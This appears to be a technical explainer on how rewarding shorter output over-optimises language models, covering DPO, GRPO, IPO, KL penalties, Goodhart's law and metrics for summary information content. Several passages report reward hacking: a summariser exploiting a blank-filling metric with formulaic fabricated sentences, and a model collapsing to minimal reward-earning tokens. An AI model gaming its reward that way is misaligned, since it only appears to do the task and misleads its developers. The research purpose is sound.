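# Rewarding language models for shorter output: length over-optimisation, and rules that weigh brevity against information content

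## Background: proxy measures, preference training and length

Developers of language models, the programs that write the answers in chatbots and coding assistants, often want those models to write less. Suppose a developer has a model summarise a few thousand news articles and scores each summary only by its word count, giving shorter summaries higher scores. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. For an 800-word article about a city budget, the model might at first write 90 words that give the size of the deficit, the planned cuts and the date of the vote. A 40-word version with the same three facts scores higher, and most readers would agree that it is better. "City passes budget" scores higher still, and an empty page scores highest, although neither includes any of those facts.

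Word count in this example is a proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to score and that the developer rewards in place of the true objective, which is a short text that tells the reader what matters in the article. As the text shrinks from 90 words to 40, both the score and the text improve. Somewhere below 40 words, further cuts still raise the score but make the text worse for the reader. Pushing a proxy measure past that point is called over-optimisation, or length over-optimisation when the proxy is shortness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses R(x, y) for the true reward of an output y to a prompt x, and R̃(x, y) for the proxy. Training raises the average of R̃, while the developer cares about the average of R.

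Brevity also differs from conciseness. A text is brief if it has few words or tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. It is concise if an editor could not cut any words without loss. A 400-word summary of a long court ruling can therefore be concise without being brief. A computer can measure brevity by counting, but judging conciseness requires knowing what the source contained and what the reader needed from it.

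*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a careful measurement of over-optimisation in models trained at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. The usual automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. The team considered it a rough proxy for quality and built a better one, a reward model, which is a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. They then optimised summarisers against an early version of this reward model to increasing degrees and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' approval fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people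 liked less. When the team optimised for ROUGE instead, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

### Training on preference pairs: DPO

Stiennon and colleagues used the method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer first fits a reward model r to human comparisons, then trains the language model to raise the reward, minus a charge for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model:

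$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y in answer to x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement.

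Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The probability of an output under π\* is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by Z(x) so that all the probabilities sum to one. An output that the reference model would almost never write therefore stays rare unless its reward is large compared with β. Solving the equation for r gives β log(π\*/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). The second term is the same for any two outputs to one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The first term is the implicit reward, which is high when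 the trained model gives an output a much higher probability than the reference model does.

The training data are preference pairs: for each prompt, one output labelled as chosen (y_w) and one as rejected (y_l). A standard formula for comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that the first output wins. It does so with the logistic function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DPO puts the implicit reward in place of r. Let r̂_w be the implicit reward of the chosen output, β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)), and let r̂_l be the same quantity for the rejected output y_l. The loss for one pair is then

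$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

and training lowers its average over all pairs. At the start the model and the reference model are identical, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has made the chosen summary about 150 times more probable than it was, and the rejected one about 150 times less. The implicit rewards are then +0.5 and −0.5, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. With β at 0.5 the same movement would have brought the loss below 0.01 and left almost nothing to gain. A large β thus lets the model fit the labels while it stays close to the reference model, and a small β drives it further away.

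Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger change when the implicit rewards rank the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. The reference model constrains training less than the formula suggests. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) argue in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of such methods, that DPO limits drift from the reference model only at the final optimum, not during training, which makes overfitting easier.

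The labels can come from people, another language model, or a program with a fixed rule. A program that always marks the shorter summary as chosen produces perfectly consistent labels, and DPO can train on them just as it does on human judgements. Each label records only which summary was chosen, so this program gives a summary the same label whether it is one word shorter than its rival or fifty.

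### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas reinforcement learning trains on outputs the model writes during training. A reward function or reward model scores these outputs, an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable, and the updated model writes the next round. One practical difficulty is that a score of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues used, handles this with an extra network, often as large as the language model, that learns to predict what score to expect.

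*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the average score of that group serves as the expectation. For output i with reward r_i, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of outputs in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. When the reward judges the whole output, every token in it receives the same advantage. Outputs above the group average become more probable and outputs below it less so, within a cap on how far one update can push. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method saves the memory that the extra network would occupy but usually needs many more samples per prompt. DeepSeek drew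 64 for each question.

Suppose the news summariser writes four summaries of one article, of 90, 60, 40 and 10 words, and the reward is minus the word count. The average length is 50 words and the standard deviation is about 29, so the advantages are −1.37, −0.34, +0.34 and +1.37. Training therefore reinforces the ten-word summary most strongly, regardless of its content.

In mathematics and programming, the reward is often a simple check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if not. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the comparison, which matters once a length penalty is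 added to the reward.

DeepSeek kept a KL term in the loss, with a weight of 0.04, to hold the model near the reference model. But *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on models that call software tools while solving mathematical problems, leaves the term out. The reward then has to specify everything the developer wants, because no other term in the objective pulls the model back towards its original way of writing.

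### Why developers reward brevity

Output tokens take computing time, make users wait, and on many services count against a usage limit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes an effort to reduce them. Its model Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a great deal, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic reduced the output through training, prompting and product changes. One prompt change, in the programming assistant Claude Code, asked the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more, and the text between tool calls to 25. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. While investigating complaints about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and withdrew the instruction four days after release. Because this was an instruction and not a training reward,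 it isn't evidence about how training behaves. It does show that a saving in length can be easier to measure than a loss in quality, since Anthropic could count the words saved from the first day but missed the drop until it tested more widely.

Saving the reader's time is the other reason to prefer short output, and in summarisation it is part of the task. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed a post to someone who would read only the summary. By that standard alone, the best summary would be the whole post, so they asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. They acknowledged that a shorter or longer summary might be better, depending on how much coverage a reader wants to give up for conciseness. Brevity is therefore part of what the developer wants, along with faithfulness to the post, which is harder to measure.

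Preference training itself tended to make answers longer, which gave developers a further reason to reward shorter output. Stiennon and colleagues found the cause in their reward model. They had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of human judges. When the edits made the summary shorter, the rate was only 62.6% for the reward model, against 76.4% for the humans.

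Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in PPO training comes from longer answers. They compared outputs of similar length from before and after training on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions, average length rose from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when length was held roughly constant. The remaining share was 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions, where answers were already near the length limit before training. The team then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a longer target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary training. The judges were language models that may have been biased towards longer answers, so this similar result is weaker evidence than the comparison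 of outputs of similar length.

The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found it in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In one dialogue dataset, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7; for Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Models trained on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long, well outside the range of the data, and a smaller β made them longer still. There is no obvious reason why a slight bias towards short answers in the labels would be safer than this slight bias towards long ones.

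By 2026, reward models no longer all favoured longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). They then counted how often each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The oldest model did so 49.5% of the time with the normal answer, which is about chance, and 83.7% with the padded one. Padding lowered the rate for all four newer models, including one from the Allen Institute for AI, where it fell from 81.2% to 56.2%.

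Fein and colleagues trace the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for longer answers. The curation seems to have overcorrected, at least in mathematics, where extra words add nothing to a right answer. On a broader benchmark, newer models in the same study still gave longer answers higher scores, which may reflect bias or the fact that fuller answers are often better. Correcting the language model instead of the reward model also has side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to GRPO, answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

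The language models now often used in place of human labellers also differ from one another in how they judge length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five of them on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Zero was neutral, and positive scores favoured the longer answer. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When one answer was missing part of its content, all five models picked the complete version at least 88% of the time.

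## Why rewarding shortness alone ends in nearly empty outputs

Outputs can get shorter during training for several reasons, often without harm. Length over-optimisation is a stretch of training in which average output length falls because the training reward favours shorter outputs, and the average true reward falls too. If the average true reward holds steady or rises, the shortening is welcome.

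Training often shortens outputs without reducing overall performance. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a change to the DPO loss that makes it less sensitive to length. Outputs became 10–40% shorter and performance improved. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model further on eight mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers and none for brevity. Over four benchmarks, its average output fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The gain came entirely from a science test, where accuracy rose by 12.5 points. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 3 points on the three mathematics tests, so a developer who cared only about mathematics would have traded a little accuracy for shorter outputs.

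A token limit also produces short outputs, but it cuts the text off at exactly the limit, often in mid-sentence, and the model does not learn to write less. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses a reward that gives zero to an answer that runs into the limit and applies a separate penalty that grows with length.

Training instability is harder to tell apart from over-optimisation. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to pick the better of two research ideas, with a reward for the right answer in the right format. Near step 24,000, its outputs suddenly grew very long and its rewards dropped sharply. The length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, and the rewards returned to their earlier level. The model had stopped reasoning and wrote only the tokens that earned the reward.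 In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 under a reward for accuracy alone. Neither reward penalised length, but the outputs could still shrink because the explanation itself earned nothing. A developer who sees outputs shrink under a length penalty therefore needs a comparison run without the penalty to tell whether it is the cause.

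### The argument from deletion

The case against rewarding shortness alone rests on three premises:

1. Deleting any word raises the reward.
2. The size of the rise does not depend on what the word conveyed.
3. Training tries shorter outputs and makes them more probable.

If all three conditions hold, outputs shrink until they can't get any shorter. In a city budget summary that contains the phrase "the deficit of $12 million", deleting "$12" raises the reward as much as deleting "the", because each is one word. Early training can look like a success because the first deletions mostly remove padding.

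A developer can change the reward so that this argument no longer applies. If the reward peaks at a target length, as in the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, cutting text below that length no longer raises it. If the developer adds a reward for content, some deletions lower the total reward. The second change needs care. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, naively mixing a length penalty with a reward for correct answers often lowers performance. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes methods that penalise length only when the answer is correct.

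The third premise is empirical, since training cannot reinforce a short output that the model never writes. In practice the lengths of sampled outputs vary, and GRPO responds to even small differences. Suppose training has already shortened the news summariser's outputs to 11, 10, 9 and 8 words. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, about as large as when the four summaries ranged from 90 words to 10. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards, as Fatemi and colleagues point out. When only length is rewarded, a penalty of 0.001 per word therefore gives the same advantages as a penalty of 1, and the pressure to shorten stops only when every output in the group has the same length.

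Raheja and Pochhi state that when training has no KL term, the best model puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. If the reward is for shortness alone, that output is the empty text, or the shortest one the system allows.

### The best model under a penalty for drift

Most training does include some charge for drifting from the reference model, so it is worth working out how much protection that charge gives. Let |y| be the number of words in output y and c the charge per word. With −c|y| as the reward, the usual objective of reward minus drift charge becomes

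$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-c\,|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Divide by β, write k for c/β, and put both terms under one logarithm:

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{-k|y|}}{\pi(y|x)}\right] = \log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{-k|y|}$$

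Log Z(x) does not depend on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the single best model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues give this proof for any reward in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). Park and colleagues use a version of the formula that also includes a reward for quality, and setting that reward to zero gives the formula here.

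The penalty's effect on the best model depends on k, the penalty per word divided by β. With β at 0.1, a penalty of 0.005 per word gives k = 0.05. Halving β has the same effect on the best model as doubling the penalty.

Suppose the reference model continues after each word with probability 0.98 and otherwise stops. Output lengths follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 50 words. Under π\*, each further word multiplies an output's probability by an extra factor of e^(−k), so the continuation probability becomes 0.98 e^(−k) and the mean length becomes 1/(1 − 0.98 e^(−k)).

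| Cost per word, k | Continuation probability | Mean length in words | Share with one word | Share with 40 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 50 | 2% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | about 15 | 7% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | about 2.5 | 41% | under two in a billion |

With the higher length penalty, the trained model almost never produces the 40-word summary that served the reader best. The short texts it produces instead are not especially good. The factor e^(−k|y|) is the same for all texts of the same length, so ten-word summaries have the same relative probabilities in the trained model as in the reference model. If the reference model's ten-word summaries usually leave out the deficit, the trained model's will too.

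The lengths of real summaries do not follow a geometric distribution, and how fast they collapse depends on their spread. A small increase in k lowers the mean length by about that increase multiplied by the variance of the lengths. If the reference model's summaries cluster around 50 words in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, setting k to 0.05 lowers the mean only to 45, but setting it to 0.5 lowers the mean to about 8. The mean keeps falling as k rises, and in the limit only the shortest text that the reference model could produce remains.

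### Preference labels that always favour the shorter text

In the derivation above, the developer sets k. When DPO is used with a program that labels the shorter text in every pair as chosen, nobody sets k, and the labels push it up without limit.

The cause is the DPO loss, −log σ(m), where m is the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected texts. The loss keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero, so when the shorter text always wins, widening the margin always lowers the average loss. If the shorter text won only 80% of the time, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of the shorter text, and would rise beyond that.

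Training can also widen all the margins together, because preferences for the shorter text never contradict each other. If the implicit reward is −c|y|, a pair whose texts differ by ten words has a margin of 10c, and increasing c improves the fit to every pair. The model with this implicit reward is the π\* of the previous derivation, with k = c/β. For any fixed β, k grows without limit as c does, and the outputs shrink towards the shortest available text.

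Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved more generally that if one output is always preferred to another, the optimal policy gives the losing output zero probability at any β. They also ran simulations with three abstract options, a uniform reference model and labels that ranked the options consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put all the probability on the top option at every β they tried. These toy experiments used no text, and the team left tests on language models to later work, but the argument about the loss doesn't depend on model size.

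In practice, the training procedure limits the drift. A large β still helps, because the model moves less to reach a given margin. Each update shrinks as the margin m grows, in proportion to σ(−m), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 at a margin of 5. The learning rate and the number of steps then determine how far the model drifts. Early stopping, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention as a standard safeguard, ends the run before the outputs become too short, but the developer still has to know what length is too short, and the labels don't contain that information.

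Using a separate reward model gives some protection that DPO lacks. Fitting perfectly consistent labels exactly would also require infinite differences in reward, but the team observed that reward models in practice underfit such labels and learn finite values. The KL term can therefore still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

As a remedy, the team proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's ever-falling loss with a squared error. For each pair, training moves the log-probability ratio between chosen and rejected text towards a target 1/(2β) above its value under the reference model, and overshooting the target raises the loss. With two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model, one of which is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred output a probability of 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1. DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

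In the geometric example, when the reference model writes both texts in every pair, IPO's best model multiplies an output's probability by exp(p/β), where p is the probability that the output is shorter than its rival, with ties counting half. Since p cannot exceed 1, the tilt towards short texts is bounded. The mean length is about 38 words when β is 1, and about 6 when β is 0.1. IPO makes β effective again, but a developer who sets it low still gets nearly empty summaries. β may also give less control than these figures suggest. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss fixes only the ratio between the two texts in a pair, so the model as a whole can still move far from the reference model.

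### Whether the reference model prevents the failure

A defender of the simple length reward may reply, with some justification, that these are limiting cases and that a sensible β keeps the model close to its original way of writing. With k at 0.05, the example ends at 15 words rather than one, and the change is smaller still for a model whose output lengths vary little.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model gives only weak protection, though, because it grows with the logarithm of an output's improbability, while the reward for brevity grows with the number of words cut. In the geometric example, the reference model writes a one-word summary 2% of the time. A model that writes only one-word summaries has a divergence of log(1/0.02), or 3.9, so its drift penalty is 3.9β. Its summaries are 49 words shorter on average, which reduces the length penalty by 49c. It therefore scores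 higher than the unchanged model once c exceeds about 0.08β. Even if the reference model wrote one-word summaries only once in a million times, the drift penalty would be just 13.8β, and a length penalty of about 0.28β per word would be enough to outweigh it.

Experiments also suggest that closeness to the reference model is a poor guide to length. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two in their DPO models. Models trained with a small β and a length penalty wrote answers about as long as those trained with a large β and no penalty, although they had moved much further from the reference model. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four problems that it could never solve, so every advantage was zero and only the KL term remained. The outputs soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, which the team suggests is probably because shorter responses incur a smaller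 KL penalty. In theory, a model trained on that term alone should stay where it started, since the divergence is zero there. The collapse may therefore come from how the training code estimates and applies the term, and the result is from a single run with a small model. Still, it is hard to treat the KL term as a safeguard against short outputs when outputs collapsed under that term alone.

A developer could tune k until it gives good summaries of news articles, but there is no reason to expect the same value to suit court rulings, because the penalty per word is the same whatever the source contains. Tuning k this way is in effect choosing a length by hand, which an instruction to write about 40 words would do more directly.

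### Whether a reader who wants brevity is well served

Rewarding shortness alone fails even readers who want the shortest possible text. Suppose a reader values each of the three facts in the budget story (the deficit, the cuts and the date of the vote) as much as the time it takes to read 30 words.

| Summary | Words | Facts | Reader's net gain | Reward for shortness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 90 | 3 | 0 | −90 |
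| Tightened version | 40 | 3 | 50 | −40 |
| "City passes budget" | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Empty page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This reader dislikes every added word but still strongly prefers the 40-word version. The reward for shortness also ranks 40 words above 90, but it ranks anything under 40 words higher still, while the reader ranks it lower. The two rankings would match at every length only if no fact in the article were worth the time it takes to read, and then the reader would have no use for a summary.

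Readers can also deal with excess length more easily than missing information, because they can skim a summary that is too long. If a summary leaves out the date of the vote, a reader who needs it must go back to the article, and may not realise that there was a date to look for.

### Which form of Goodhart's law this is

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Researchers now apply his name to any case in which pursuing a measure spoils its connection with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

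- In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting high scores also selects lucky errors.
- In the extremal form, selection pushes the measure into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
- In the causal form, the person in charge changes the measure directly, or something linked to it, and so breaks the link with the goal.
- In the adversarial form, another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

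Length over-optimisation is mainly a case of extremal Goodhart, because shorter summaries stop being better once the padding has gone. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of break a change in regime. In their simplest model, the goal rises with the measure on both sides of the boundary, but with a different offset on each side. Shortening does more damage than in that model, because cutting past the boundary makes summaries worse.

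Random error cannot explain the nearly empty outputs. Under the regressional form of Goodhart's law, outputs with very high scores are worse than their scores suggest, but still better on average than outputs with low scores. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make a related distinction between a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, and a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts. Shortening a summary from 40 words to none is an example of the strong form.

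Shortness may also accompany quality without causing it. In a collection of summaries by people, the short ones may be better because skilled editors wrote them. Training a model on length reproduces the shortness but not the skill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the opposite case, in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to favour length, and optimisation yields long answers that are no better.

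The adversarial form applies only if one counts the summariser as an agent with its own goals. The derivations above don't require this. A model with no goals would also learn to produce nearly empty outputs, because the update rule raises the probability of whatever scored well.

The choice of remedy depends on which form the problem takes. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the regressional form is the easiest to beat, because one can estimate the error and correct for it, while the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. Counting words more precisely would not help, because a word count has no measurement error to correct. The problem is what the count leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, as summarised in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), study this problem of omitted preferences in general. A developer can either stop the optimisation early or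 measure what the deletions remove.

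## Measuring how much information a short text keeps

To find out what a deletion removed, a developer needs a score for information content, which is how much of the source's important content a reader could recover from the output. No program can compute this directly, so the available scores count something simpler, such as shared words or correct answers. Like word count, these scores are proxies that training can over-optimise.

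### Shared words

ROUGE can be split into recall and precision. Recall is the share of the words in the human-written reference that also appear in the summary, and precision is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the reference. Suppose the reference is "City faces $12 million deficit and cuts library hours". The headline "City cuts library hours" contains four of the nine words and no others, so its recall is 44% and its precision is 100%. Without a reference, a developer can compare the summary with the source article instead, but then a summary that copies the whole article has perfect recall.

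A bad summary can easily get high recall, even at a fixed length. "City faces $12 million surplus and cuts library hours" has only one wrong word, so its recall is 89%, twice that of the true headline. Word order barely affects recall. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Summary Loop* that Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a summariser on ROUGE in 2018 and got unreadable summaries.

In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) ran four summarisers on news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail to measure how ROUGE changes with length. One of the four picked whole sentences from the article at random. Recall rose with length for all four. F1, an average of recall and precision that researchers had by then adopted to penalise excess length, declined only in summaries of more than about 100 words. The 16 systems that Sun and colleagues re-examined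 wrote between 43 and 85 words on average, and across that range the random summariser's F1 rose from 0.245 to 0.296 through length alone.

Sun and colleagues correct for length by dividing a system's F1 by the F1 of random sentences of the same total length. They point out that dividing by word count would not work, because F1 does not rise linearly with length. TextRank, a summariser that selects an article's most central sentences, had an F1 of 0.345 at 50 words and 0.363 at 71. After the correction, the scores were 1.33 and 1.26, so the shorter version scored higher. Across all 16 systems, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.50 to 0.21. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may slightly favour short summaries, which can more easily beat random sentences by a wide margin.

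### Filling in blanks

Laban and colleagues built a measure that needs no reference summary. A program blanks out every occurrence of the 15 words most characteristic of an article, meaning those that are frequent in it but rare in other news. A network called the coverage model then predicts the missing words from the summary and the blanked article. The raw coverage score is the share of blanks it fills correctly.

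The coverage model can guess some blanks from the rest of the article. If the word "Chile" is visible, "Santiago" is a good guess next to "capital". The team therefore subtracted the score that the coverage model reaches with an empty summary:

$$\mathrm{NormCov}(D,S) = \mathrm{RawCov}(D,S) - \mathrm{RawCov}(D,\text{empty})$$

where D is the article and S the summary. The empty summary scores 33%, which is worth remembering when reading the raw figures. Headlines of about 9 words let the coverage model fill 48% of the blanks, and summaries of about 45 words let it fill 73%. Across three collections of summaries written by people, the correlation between length and raw coverage was 0.56.

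The score also depends on how well the words are chosen. The first 46 words of an article filled 65% of the blanks, 8 percentage points fewer than human summaries of the same length, even though the opening uses the article's exact wording and the summaries reword it. The human text also scored higher at 10 words, but slightly lower at 24.

A list of keywords such as "deficit, library, council, Tuesday" would score well on this measure because it helps fill in the blanks, even though it doesn't tell the reader how the items are related. The team anticipated this and added a fluency score, based on the probability a language model assigns to the text. Even so, their summariser learned to write everything in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", using names from the article whether or not those people had talked. The team then added a penalty for using the same word in the same position in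 more than half of the last 100 summaries. Two further penalties discouraged repeated phrases and unfinished sentences.

These repairs stopped the cheats the team had noticed, but the measure still did not directly reward accuracy. The first author checked 200 summaries without knowing which system had written them, and found that 24% contradicted the article, compared with 11% and 31% for two systems trained on human summaries. One summary reported that British couples were choosing religious weddings, when the article was about the decline of such weddings. The words "religious" and "couples" fill the same blanks whether the summary is right or wrong.

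### Questions and key facts

Questions can test relations that fill-in-the-blank tests cannot. Laban and colleagues describe a method by Scialom and colleagues (2019) in which one network generates questions about the document and a second answers them using only the summary. For the budget story, the questions might be "How large is the deficit?" and "When is the vote?". This method measures what the summary kept. Measuring whether the summary is true requires drawing the questions from the summary and answering them from the source.

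If most of the generated questions are about names, dates and amounts, a summariser trained to answer them will fill its text with those details. "$12 million. 4 March. Mayor Ortiz." would answer three such questions, but a reader who hadn't seen the questions would learn almost nothing from it. Laban and colleagues avoided full questions because generating good ones was still hard and nobody knew how many a document needs. Five questions, for instance, leave most of a long article untested. The answering model can also get some questions right without a summary, for example by guessing that a city council approves the city's budget. The subtraction used for blanks is therefore useful here too.

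A developer can instead write down what the summary ought to contain. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, use key facts, short sentences that each carry a single piece of information. A language model compares a summary with the source and with the list of key facts, and returns three percentages:

- faithfulness, the share of the summary's sentences that agree with the source
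- completeness, the share of the key facts that the summary covers
- conciseness, the share of the summary's sentences that match some key fact

If the key facts of the budget story are the deficit, the cuts and the date of the vote, a summary with one sentence on the deficit and one on the mayor's career has a completeness of 33%, because it covers one of the three facts, and a conciseness of 50%, because one of its two sentences contains a key fact. The full article would score 100% on completeness. A single true sentence about the deficit would score 100% on conciseness, even if it rambled for 80 words, because the score counts sentences and ignores their length. In the automatic version, the key facts come from a reference summary, so anything its writer left out counts as padding.

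Song and colleagues collected such scores for 125,000 summaries by 13 models and used them to label preference pairs for DPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each of the three percentages alone and on their average.

| Labels based on | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Faithfulness | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
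| Completeness | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| Conciseness | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| Average of the three | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

Training on conciseness alone nearly doubled the conciseness score but lowered completeness by 9 points. The labels did not mention word counts, and they neither rewarded nor penalised cutting a useful sentence. Training on the average improved all three scores. A Llama 3 model produced both the training labels and these scores, which could inflate the trained models' results, but human annotators agreed on the direction of the changes. On 70 documents, they found that training on the average raised completeness from 63.6% to 69.7% and conciseness from 78.4% to 95.9%.

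The judge's scoring format made a large difference. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave each summary a single mark from 1 to 5, its marks correlated with human scores at 0.47. Three separate marks from 1 to 5 raised the correlation to 0.59, and the three percentages raised it to 0.65. Summaries by older, smaller systems made up 81% of the rejected texts with the separate marks, against 31% with percentages. The trained model seems to have learned more from the coarse marks about which kind of system wrote a text than about what the text had left out.

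### Why information alone favours long texts

The argument from deletion also applies to additions. Adding a sentence to a summary cannot lower its recall or remove a key fact already covered, and it usually helps, or at least does not hurt, a network that uses the summary to fill blanks or answer questions. The complete source therefore always ranks at or near the top. Rewarding information alone pushes outputs towards long texts, the opposite of the empty outputs that result from rewarding shortness alone.

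Laban and colleagues avoided this by giving each summariser a fixed budget of 10, 24 or 46 words. The model with the 10-word budget soon learned to use nearly all of it, averaging 9.7 words by the end. Without a budget, how much summaries lengthen depends on the training, as does the effect of rewarding shortness. When Song and colleagues trained on completeness alone, conciseness fell by only 1.2 points, perhaps because the summaries compared in DPO came from other models and were already a sensible length.

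People who rate summaries also tend to favour longer ones. Sun and colleagues had crowd workers judge the output of six systems on 60 articles, and the correlation between average length and rated informativeness was 0.96. When they let one simple system, which copies the start of the article, write up to 110 words instead of 50, its rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7. Systems that wrote longer summaries also tended to do better on questions about verbosity and unnecessary content, which the team had expected to favour shorter summaries, although with six systems neither result was statistically significant. Replacing an automatic measure with human ratings of informativeness would therefore not remove the pressure towards length.

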